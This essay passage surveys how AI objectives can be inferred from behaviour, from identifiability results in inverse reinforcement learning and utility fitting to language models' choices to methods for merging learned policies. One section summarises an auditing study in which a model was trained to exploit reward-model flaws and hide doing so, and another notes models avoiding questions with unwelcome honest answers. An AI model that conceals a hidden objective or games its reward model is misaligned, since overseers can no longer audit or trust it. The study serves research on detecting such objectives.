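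Surprisingly, an agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. The standard model of a fallible agent, called Boltzmann-rational, picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power β × utility. A higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 3, the two versions of Alice behave differently:

| Alice's utilities for x, y and z | Picks x | Picks y | Picks z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 56% | 41% | 3% |
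| 1, 0.1, 0 | 90% | 6% | 4% |

When Alice likes y almost as much as x, she often picks y by mistake. Skalse and colleagues proved that the policy of an agent that errs in this way determines its reward function up to potential-based shaping and one other kind of change, which is also harmless as long as the environment stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a similar result to environments with infinitely many situations and actions.

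But the observer has to be right about how Alice makes mistakes. Suppose her utilities for x, y and z are 1, 0.9 and 0, but she makes random mistakes, picking x 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. An observer who thinks she is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that she values y and z equally, and the merged agent will never pick the compromise. Skalse and Abate found that an observer who uses the Boltzmann model will still rank all policies correctly if only β is wrong, but any other error can make the ranking wrong. An observer who assumes that the agent is optimal can't rely on the result if that assumption is wrong in any way.

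Even a mistake about β matters in a merger, because it rescales the inferred utilities. If Alice picks apples over pears 88% of the time, the difference in utility could be 2 if β is 1, or 1 if β is 2. An observer who assumes the same β for everyone will therefore give a careful agent more weight than a careless one with identical preferences. Normalising the utilities afterwards removes this error.

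### Agents whose rationality is unknown

The ambiguity is much worse if the observer doesn't know how an agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which takes any reward function and produces a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to guess both. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so the observer can't rule out any reward function from the policy alone.

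Applied to Alice, who always picks x, their argument allows at least four explanations:

- She wants x and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants nothing and picks x out of habit.
- Her only goal is to perform whatever action she does perform, as in Bales's example.
- She hates x and always picks the worst option.

If we believed the last explanation, we might set Alice's utilities at −1, −0.9 and 0. Adding Bob's gives −1 for x, −0.4 for y and 1 for z, so the merged agent would pick z, Bob's favourite and the option Alice never chose.

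Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour probably won't reveal what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program can also produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The habit explanation needs hardly anything beyond the policy, so it is one of the simplest. The explanation in which Alice wants the reverse and plans in reverse is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one. A realistic account of a human would probably be longer than any of the degenerate explanations, because it has to specify every bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

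This result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would do this. They also note that people usually agree about what others want, and infer that people share assumptions not learned from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones would be enough.

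For AIs, some of those assumptions are easy to defend. Developers don't train AIs to fail at their own goals, so two AIs can reasonably assume that neither always picks what it likes least. It is harder to tell a dislike from a lack of skill. Suppose Alice's AI never uses a certain drill. It may object to the drill, or it may not know how to work it. If the successor inherits skill with drills from Bob's AI, it should use the drill only if Alice's AI had no objection to it.

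### Asking about lotteries

If Alice is rational and willing to answer questions, we can tell her two utility functions apart with a single choice. We offer her y for certain or a fair coin toss between x and z. The toss is worth 0.5 to her, so she takes y if y is worth 0.9 and the toss if y is worth 0.1. With von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, we can find y's utility to within about 0.001 by asking ten such questions at different odds.

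Skalse and colleagues showed that the method also works for agents that act over many steps. Choices among lotteries over whole courses of action determine the reward function up to shaping, multiplication by a positive number and the rewards for steps the agent can never take. Of these, only the multiplication affects the merger. We learn much less from choices between outcomes that are certain. We may learn that Alice ranks x above y and y above z, but her utility for y could still lie anywhere between her utilities for the other two.

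In a world without chance, we therefore can't observe Bob's attitude to risk. If we only see him take the largest pile of grain on offer, his utility could be proportional to his share or to its square root. An observer who guesses wrong can distort the Nash solution as much as Bob's lie did, even if Bob is honest.

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) studies how to infer an agent's attitude to risk when its reward function is already known. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that agents don't care about risk. Someone with €1,000 may gamble on winning €150 or nothing, while the same person with no money may prefer a safe €50. Methods that look only at the current choice cannot explain both decisions. They therefore model the agent as having a utility function over its total reward. They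 show that behaviour in one environment usually leaves many such functions possible, and that watching the agent in several environments narrows them down.

### Watching an agent in several environments

An agent that won't answer questions may still face choices in its work that reveal its preferences. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) imagine an observer who can place an agent in any environment and watch what it does. They divide the ambiguity about the agent's utility function into two kinds. Experimental ambiguity disappears when the observer chooses the environments well, and the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. Representational ambiguity, such as an unknown multiplier on the utility function, always remains. Amin and Singh call it superficial, which is true for one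 agent, but in a merger the multiplier affects how much weight each agent's utility function gets.

If an agent makes mistakes in a known way, observing it in two environments may be enough to determine its reward function up to a constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed this for agents that deliberately choose with some randomness. In one environment, behaviour doesn't reveal potential-based shaping in the reward function, because the shaping terms cancel along every route. If the same actions lead to different places in a second environment, those terms no longer cancel there, and usually only an added constant remains undetectable. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives exact conditions for this, using several experts who share one reward function but face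 different environments.

These results assume that the observer has a correct model of how the agents choose. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the environments meet the usual condition and two experts are very close to optimal for the inferred reward function, but a policy trained on that function does badly in a third environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not assume that any agent is optimal. Its method starts with all the reward functions that fit one imperfect agent's behaviour and rules out more with each additional agent. This could help if many copies of an AI share a goal.

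Observing an agent in more environments can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which the agent's utility function is the opposite of what it seems to be and the agent always chooses the action that function ranks lowest. Such an agent behaves like an ordinary agent in every environment.

### A merger changes the environment

The merged agent has both agents' resources, so it can do things that neither could do alone. An ambiguity about either agent's utility function that was harmless before the merger may then matter.

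Suppose Alice's AI owns land that it can sell or dig up. Selling is worth 1.5, and digging produces iron or copper with equal probability. The AI digs. This fits a reward of 4 for iron and 0 for copper, but it also fits 1 for iron and 3 for copper, because digging is worth 2 on average under both. Bob's AI then brings to the merger a detector that raises the chance of iron to 90%. Digging is now worth 3.6 under the first reward function and 1.2 under the second, so the successor should dig in the first case and sell in the second.

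The other harmless change that Skalse and colleagues found moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. They proved that if the odds of those results change, a reward function that fitted the old environment perfectly may give the action any average value in the new one. Skalse and Abate showed that the guarantee can fail completely even when the two environments are very similar, and that changing the discount factor causes the same problem. Both results are about the worst case, so an inferred reward function may still work well in practice. They also allow rewards to depend on where an action leads, as most goals do.

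Alice's choices may look the same whether she likes red and green cake equally and is 90% sure the cake will be red, or thinks the colours equally likely and enjoys red cake nine times as much. Critch and Russell's rule treats these cases alike, but a merger that averages priors does not. Suppose Bob thinks the colours equally likely. In the first case, the average probability of red is 70%, so the merged agent values red and green cakes for Alice in the ratio 7 to 3. In the second, the average is 50% and the ratio is 9 to 1.

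Knowing the utility function doesn't always settle what an agent would do, either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its utility function is known, and it has learnt the exact effects of both treatments on its current patients. The first treatment succeeds for 40% of them and the second for 60%, so the AI picks the second. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. On one model of the disease that fits all the data, the first treatment would succeed for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. On another that also fits, the rates would be 80% and 40%. The AI's past choices don't show which model it uses, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose for them.

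Bellot and colleagues also derive a test for when past behaviour rules out an action. The test is easier to pass if the new conditions were common in the data. Alice and Bob can therefore learn most about each other from situations like those their successor will face. But many of the gains from merging may come from situations neither has faced.

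## Can the objective of a trained model be read today?

A language model is an opaque policy, but unlike a chess network it can answer questions. Researchers can ask it to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and look for a utility function that fits its answers. To use such a function in a merger, Alice and Bob would need it to rank outcomes on a scale fine enough to add to another agent's. They would also need some assurance that the model acts on it.

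A function can summarise a model's answers without helping to produce them. Someone could fit piece values to the moves of the chess network BT4, find that a bishop is worth 3.1 points, and use the values to predict many of the network's moves. Changing the 3.1 to 4 would not change how BT4 plays, because the number exists only in the observer's formula. Shannon's program uses its formula to choose moves, so the same edit there would change how it plays.

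### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In the best-known attempt, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also averaged over both orders of the options, because some models keep picking the same letter when a choice is close.

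They then fitted what statisticians call a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random number that varies around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability that the language model picks x over y is then

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t.

Suppose Alice is a language model that picks x over y 84% of the time and y over z 98% of the time, and the square root in the formula is 1 for every pair. Then x is about 1 unit above y, and y is about 2 units above z, so if z is worth 0, y is worth about 2 and x about 3. The distances come entirely from how often Alice's answers vary. If she picked x over y every time, we would know only that the gap was large.

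Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by how decisive a model's choices were, how often its preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, and how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. All three measures improved as models became larger or more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25%. Some of this coherence is easy to achieve because some outcomes on the list are very far apart in value. For example, almost any agent would prefer receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

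Later experiments support the basic finding. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models' choices about saving lives and about government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. If Alice and Bob need only a rough ranking and accept one based on forced choices, they can get it today.

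### When the answer format changes

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when answering on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

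The size of the exchange rate also depends on how Mazeika and colleagues calculated it. They fitted the curve a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in a country. If two countries have the same a, but their values of b differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is e raised to the power 1.15/a, which is about 3 to 1 if a is 1 and about 10 to 1 if a is 0.5. A model whose utility rises only slowly with the number of lives can therefore appear to value nationalities very unequally, even if its preference between them is modest.

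Khan and colleagues found similar instability in opinion surveys of five models. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Mazeika and colleagues, however, found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options or placed the question inside a long software log.

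These results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues' variations all kept the forced choice, and a correlation across hundreds of outcomes can stay high even if closely matched outcomes change order. But a merged agent will often have to decide between closely matched outcomes. If it used GPT-4o's forced-choice utilities, it could sacrifice many lives for a preference that GPT-4o doesn't express when it is allowed to answer "no preference".

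Letting a model reason before it answers also changes the result. *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, a forum discussion of later attempts to measure these rates, quotes a comment by Mazeika that the rates then move much closer to 1. He compared the two sets of answers to people's quick and considered judgements, and agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. Alice and Bob would have to decide which kind of judgement their successor should inherit.

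Neutral answers are common in other settings too. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in the abstract, and compared this ranking with the one implied by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the abstract questions allowed "equal preference" or "depends" as answers, models chose one of these between 48% and 100% of the time.

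Leaving out those neutral answers made the two rankings agree much better. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they made few decisive choices. A forced choice can therefore hide whether a model has a firm preference or none.

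"Depends" and "equal preference" would also mean different things in a merger. If Alice is indifferent between two outcomes, a small improvement to one should make her prefer it. If her preferences are incomplete, it may not, and representing them takes a set of utility functions of the kind that Danan and colleagues combine. Fitting a single function treats both cases as a tie.

### Is there only one ranking?

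If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer the first after that outcome improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* using outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They made three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, and kept 100 of these ladders after several checks. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, asking each question 20 times. The table gives the share of comparisons in which, at every step up the ladder, the model chose the better version at least as often as the one below it.

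| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model was not the most coherent. The test is strict, since one extra rejection in 20 answers is enough to fail a ladder, but a model can still pass by always picking the same side, whatever the version. The failures still matter for a merger, because if the fitted function scores an improved outcome below the original, the merged agent could use resources to make things worse for Alice.

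In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young argue that some of the inconsistency isn't noise. They asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might hit. In most comparisons, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

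This cycle fails both standards in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). The weaker standard requires a model to follow a single ranking at least half the time in every comparison, and the stricter one requires 90%. The Thurstonian model can't produce such a cycle, because the outcome with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues' statistical test is broader, but its results are weaker evidence about *Utility Engineering*. The test assumes that if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x should beat z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. This follows if the noise is the same for every outcome. *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ between outcomes, so its model can break the rule without any cyclic preferences.

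As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and draws one at random for each answer. On the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B's answers fit a mixture of about four rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's fit one. A mixture often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking. OLMo 3 7B also appeared to have nearly five rankings of city populations. Cities have only one correct order by size, so some of these extra rankings probably reflect patchy knowledge rather than competing values.

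If a model contains several sets of values, fitting one utility function to its choices can hide a good compromise. Suppose Alice's utilities for x, y and z are 1, 0.9 and 0 half the time and 0, 0.9 and 1 the other half, and she always picks the better option by the set in use. She then chooses each option in any pair half the time, so the fitted function rates all three equally. But adding the two sets gives totals of 1, 1.8 and 1, so y is the best compromise. Alice would need to merge her own two sets before she could merge with Bob.

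### Is the scale fine enough to add?

A weighted sum also needs the distances between outcomes, which the Thurstonian model infers from the variation in Alice's answers. As with the Boltzmann model, the inference is safe only if her answers vary as the model assumes.

Lotteries provide an independent check. If Alice values x at 3, y at 2 and z at 0, she should find y exactly as good as a two-thirds chance of x and a one-third chance of z. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries as well as to their prizes, and compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its prizes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, whether or not the question stated the probabilities. For example, when no probabilities were stated, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of each possible candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

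This evidence is the most useful for a merger, because a scale that passes the lottery test is the kind used in the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem. But even if the average error is small, individual outcomes can still be far from their correct places on the scale.

The results are less encouraging for questions about money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a person's preferences to six language models and asked how much that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another.

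The two kinds of answer should agree. If a model estimates that the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost $200, the second would have to be $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model answers $20 when asked directly for that discount, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements of this kind, even after averaging over repeated questions.

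The models in this experiment were estimating someone else's preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that their own preferences are equally inconsistent. The result still matters for a merger in which language models represent people. If Bob's assistant works out his utility function from such questions, the amount of grain he gets may depend on which questions it used.

### Does the fitted function govern what the model does?

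Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time. The fitted function therefore predicts many open-ended answers, but even the largest models often gave a different answer from the one it predicted. The test also didn't require the models to give anything up for the option they named.

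*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made choices more consequential by requiring 20 models to start work on whichever task they picked. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles in them. So at least some fitted preferences determine which work a model takes on, though the models were still choosing between two options in a prompt.

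Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's preferences also affect the quality of its work. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low if the model's entry won. A panel of other language models compared one entry of each kind without knowing which was which.

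| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Promising outcomes the models had ranked highly made no detectable difference to the quality of their work, although the same models could clearly do better work when the prompt asked for it. They may not have believed in the sponsor, or may have put the same effort into every task they accepted. But the result for harmful outcomes shows that the sponsor's promises could affect the quality of the work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences they express motivate a model elsewhere.

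Alice and Bob therefore have to choose whether the merged agent should follow their answers or their behaviour. Suppose the function fitted to Alice's answers puts a very high value on saving a species, but she never works harder when the species is at stake. A merged agent that maximised this function would devote more resources to the species than Alice herself would.

Writing a utility function into a model has similar limits. When Mahajan and colleagues added each model's own stated ranking of values to its instructions, its choices in dilemmas often matched the ranking less well. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to copy the votes of simulated citizens, six per question. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of its open-ended answers that maximised its fitted utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Training can make a model report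 a group's preferences without making it pursue them more consistently.

### Looking inside the network

Evidence from inside a model could show whether it uses a utility function to choose. Mazeika and colleagues looked for such evidence by training linear probes to output an outcome's utility. A linear probe takes the numbers that a network computes while reading a description of the outcome, multiplies each by a learned coefficient and adds the results. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the models' answers.

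A probe gives a number for any outcome that someone can describe, so it seems close to the separable utility function that Dai hoped to find in a neural network. But a successful probe shows only that the network contains enough information to reconstruct the ranking. The network might use that information to predict what a typical person would say, for example, and make its own choices in some other way.

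To find out, researchers would have to change the numbers that the probe reads and see whether the model's decisions change accordingly, as the decisions of Shannon's program do when someone edits the value of a bishop. For a merger, they should test the model's actions as well as its answers to further "A or B?" questions. Even a probe that passed this test could, like any learnt utility function, mislead a merged agent that searched for the highest score.

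Researchers have also tested whether auditors can discover an objective that a model conceals. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model such an objective. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. For example, the documents claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid revealing that it did so.

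The model later exploited flaws it had only read about. This suggests it had learnt a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, and not just a list of habits. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective using interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find the objective.

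The successful teams obtained an explanation of why the model behaved as it did, which fitted utilities don't provide. But the explanation was in words, with no numbers for how the model would trade reward against other things. Alice and Bob could use such an audit to catch a false claim about a goal, but they would still need a scale before they could add their utilities. The researchers could also confirm the answer because they had planted the objective themselves. When Alice audits Bob, nobody can tell her whether she has found his only objective, and if he only lets her talk to him, she is in the same position as the team that failed.

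## Can learned policies be merged without reading their objectives?

Alice and Bob may not need to read their AIs' objectives if they can combine what the networks compute. Some networks estimate how much reward each action will bring, and a merged agent could add these estimates. Language models assign a probability to each possible answer, and a merged agent could average or multiply these probabilities. A programmer could also average the networks' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Adding, multiplying and averaging can each give the same result as maximising a weighted sum of the two reward functions, but only under conditions that separately trained AIs may not meet.

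### Adding value estimates

Many agents that learn from rewards estimate the value of each action, meaning the total discounted reward they expect if they take it now. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of several learners, each with its own reward function. Each learner sends its value estimates for every action to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total. If the learners sent only their favourite actions, the arbitrator couldn't tell whether another action was a good compromise, just as Alice's habit of picking x did not reveal whether y was one.

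But adding the estimates gives the wrong result if each learner has learnt to act on its own. Suppose going left gives Alice a reward of 1, going right gives Bob a reward of 1, and either move ends the task. The agent can also wait for one step, which gives no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Action | Alice's estimate | Bob's estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
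| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Alice's estimate for waiting assumes that the agent will go left at the next step, and Bob's assumes that it will go right. The merged agent therefore waits, faces the same choice again, and keeps waiting forever, so neither gets anything. Adding a move that gives each of them a reward of 0.8 wouldn't help, because the sum of 1.6 is below the 1.8 for waiting. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Russell and Zimdars with naming this fault the illusion of control.

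Russell and Zimdars repaired it by having each learner estimate the value of the policy that the merged agent actually follows. They used Sarsa, an algorithm that updates the estimate for an action using the value of the action the agent takes next. While the merged agent keeps waiting, each learner's estimate for waiting falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, then to 0.73, and so on. If each update fully replaces the old estimate, the sum of the two estimates drops below 1 after six updates and the agent moves. Waiting doesn't become attractive again, because if the agent would go left at the next step, waiting is worth 0.9 to Alice and 0 to Bob, a total of 0.9, which is less than the 1 from going left now.

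When the learners all estimate the value of the same policy, their estimates can be added. Let r_A and r_B be Alice's and Bob's reward functions. If the arbitrator multiplies Alice's estimates by a and Bob's by b, the total is the policy's value under the combined reward a × r_A + b × r_B. Russell and Zimdars report that the merged agent reaches the best policy for the summed reward with Sarsa, but not when each learner computes its values as if it alone controlled the agent. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies the same principle to a robot that chooses a point in a camera image to act on. The robot keeps a separate map of values for each part of its reward and updates every map using the next action that the robot as a whole would choose.

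Nobody has to read a reward function to use this method, but each learner has to keep receiving its own reward while the merged agent acts. If Alice and Bob trained their AIs separately, the finished networks contain the wrong kind of estimates, and adding them could produce an agent that waits forever. The AIs would have to learn again inside the merged agent, with something to calculate both rewards at every step.

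The units matter here too. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of the video game Pac-Man, in which the largest rewards are about a thousand times the smallest. If Alice's rewards were that much larger than Bob's, his would have almost no effect on a plain sum.

### Multiplying probabilities

Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from the model it started as, which researchers call the reference. The usual penalty for giving answer y with probability π(y), when the reference gives it with probability π_ref(y), is based on

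β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, the reward for an answer minus this quantity is the same for every answer, since otherwise the model could gain by moving some probability from one answer to another. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where ∝ means that we rescale the results so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose that Alice's and Bob's models have the same reference and the same β. If we raise Alice's probability for each answer to the power a, raise Bob's to the power b, and multiply them, we get

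π_A(y)^a × π_B(y)^b ∝ π_ref(y)^(a + b) × exp((a × r_A(y) + b × r_B(y)) / β).

If a and b sum to 1, this is exactly the policy we would get by training the reference on the weighted sum of the two rewards. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to combine language models without knowing their reward functions.

The table shows an example with three possible answers. The reference gives each answer a third of the time, β is 1, and Alice and Bob have equal weights.

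| | Alice's favourite | Compromise | Bob's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's reward | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bob's reward | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Alice's model | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Bob's model | 8% | 35% | 57% |
| Averaging the probabilities | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| Multiplying the probabilities | 27% | 45% | 27% |

Averaging the two models' probabilities has the same effect as tossing a coin to decide which model answers. Alice and Bob each get an expected reward of 1.17. Multiplying the probabilities instead raises this to 1.23, because the merged model chooses the compromise more often. If this merged model always gave its most likely answer, each would get 1.5.

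The merged model's choices also depend on how often the reference makes each choice. If the reference chose the compromise 10% of the time and each of the favourites 45%, the merged model would choose the compromise only 15% of the time.

The method can find the compromise because the penalty stops each model from always producing its highest-reward option, so each model behaves like the Boltzmann-rational agent. Alice's model produces the compromise 35% of the time and her favourite 57% of the time. The logarithm of 0.35/0.57 is about −0.5, which is the difference between the two rewards.

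Shi and colleagues show that without the penalty, a method that uses only the two policies can't reliably find a good compromise. Suppose there are four answers. The first is worth 1 to Alice and −1 to Bob, and the second is worth −1 to Alice and 1 to Bob. One of the other two is worth ½ to both, and the last is worth 0 to both. Alice's model always gives the first answer and Bob's always gives the second, so their policies don't reveal which of the other two is the good compromise. They prove a similar result for any penalty that lets training push an answer's probability to zero too easily, such as one based on the chi-squared divergence.

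A weak penalty causes a practical version of the same problem. Suppose the paperclip AI, with the two ores from the earlier example, chooses between making 400 paperclips and making 300 paperclips and 300 thumbtacks. If its reward is the number of paperclips, β is 1 and the reference gives both plans the same probability, the AI should choose the compromise less than once in 10⁴³ attempts. Multiplying its probabilities with the thumbtack AI's would still recover the compromise in theory, but the AI would never try such an unlikely plan during training, so nothing would correct an error in the plan's probability. Shi and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the merged model can lose when the original models are imperfect, but the limit grows with the largest error in any answer's log-probability.

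### The penalty sets the exchange rate

The result also changes if the developers used penalties of different strengths. Suppose Bob's developer set β to 0.5 instead of 1. Bob's model then responds twice as strongly to the same rewards. If we multiply the probabilities with equal weights, the merged model gives Bob's favourite answer 38% of the time and Alice's 14%.

Alice and Bob could correct this by giving her model a weight of two thirds and his a weight of one third. But they can't work out these weights from the models alone, because doubling both the reward and β leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. They would have to know how each model was trained, and would still have to bargain over whether a unit of Alice's reward should count as much as a unit of Bob's. An owner who expected a merger could also gain influence by training with a weaker penalty.

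If the models have different references, the merged model starts from a mixture of the two. An answer may then become more likely because both references favour it, even if neither reward function does.

### One word at a time

The proof applies to whole answers, but a language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. There are far too many possible answers to calculate a probability for each, so Shi and colleagues multiply the models' probabilities for the next token, choose the token with the highest result and repeat.

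This shortcut can miss the compromise. Suppose both models begin with "Go" 60% of the time and otherwise answer "Stay here". After "Go", Alice's model continues with "left" 99% of the time and "right" 1% of the time, and Bob's does the reverse. If we multiply the probabilities of whole answers, the compromise, "Stay here", gets 77%. If we multiply them one word at a time, the merged model is more likely to begin with "Go", as both models are, and it must then continue with "left" or "right". This is the illusion of control again, because each model's probability for "Go" assumes that the same model will write the next word.

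So the equivalence isn't exact when the models write token by token, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the answers' quality may suffer. Their experiments suggest the loss is often tolerable. They trained versions of Llama 2 7B to be helpful, harmless or funny, and combined them. With equal weights on all three goals, multiplying the probabilities gave 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the models' parameters. Training a new model on the combined rewards worked better for balancing harmlessness and humour. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, however, multiplying the probabilities generally did better than both other methods.

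Shi and colleagues also combined three models that differed in size and training. The models had to share a list of tokens and all run at once.

| Model | Coding | General reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7 | 49.1 | 33.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 |
| General-quality model | 27.4 | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| Merged, with equal weights | 22.0 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Merged, with 75% of the weight on the coding model | 45.1 | 53.0 | 44.0 |

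With equal weights, the merged model reasoned better than any of the three originals but was worse at coding than all of them. One possible reason is that multiplying the models' probabilities, like the geometric averaging of beliefs about the safe, gives each model something close to a veto over anything it considers very unlikely. The probabilities don't show whether a model gives a token a low probability because its owner objects to it, in which case a veto makes sense, or because the model can't write code, in which case a veto does harm.

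### Does every member gain?

Ngo, who had argued that merged agents should be coalitions, later studied the multiplication of probabilities with two co-authors. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a set of probabilities for outcomes and treat the logarithm of each probability as the agent's utility for that outcome. An agent gains from joining a group if its expected utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own. They proved that:

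- If there are only two outcomes, two different agents can't merge by multiplication so that one gains and the other doesn't lose.
- If there are three or more outcomes, some groups can merge by multiplication so that every member gains.
- Other groups can't do this, whatever positive weights they use.
- If the group averages the probabilities instead, it can never make one member better off without making another worse off than it was alone.

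The two-outcome result holds because the merged probability always lies between the original ones. If Alice chooses the first outcome 80% of the time and Bob chooses it 60% of the time, the merged agent chooses it somewhere between 60% and 80% of the time. Both prefer the first outcome, so Bob gains and Alice loses. Averaging fails more generally because the average of several sets of probabilities is typically more spread out than the originals, so the merged agent chooses unlikely outcomes too often.

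In a three-outcome example based on Lee and colleagues' construction, both agents gain from merging. Alice and Bob share a favourite outcome, which each chooses 89.9% of the time. Alice chooses a second outcome 10% of the time and a third 0.1% of the time, and Bob does the reverse. Multiplying their probabilities with equal weights raises the shared favourite to 97.8%, because each gives the other's second choice very little probability. Each agent's expected utility rises from −0.33 to −0.20.

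However, Alice could do even better alone by always choosing the shared favourite, which would give her an expected utility of −0.11. The merger helps her only by making her more decisive, and an expected utility maximiser would already choose its favourite every time. Lee and colleagues rule out this strategy because they define an agent by its probabilities, including the low ones.

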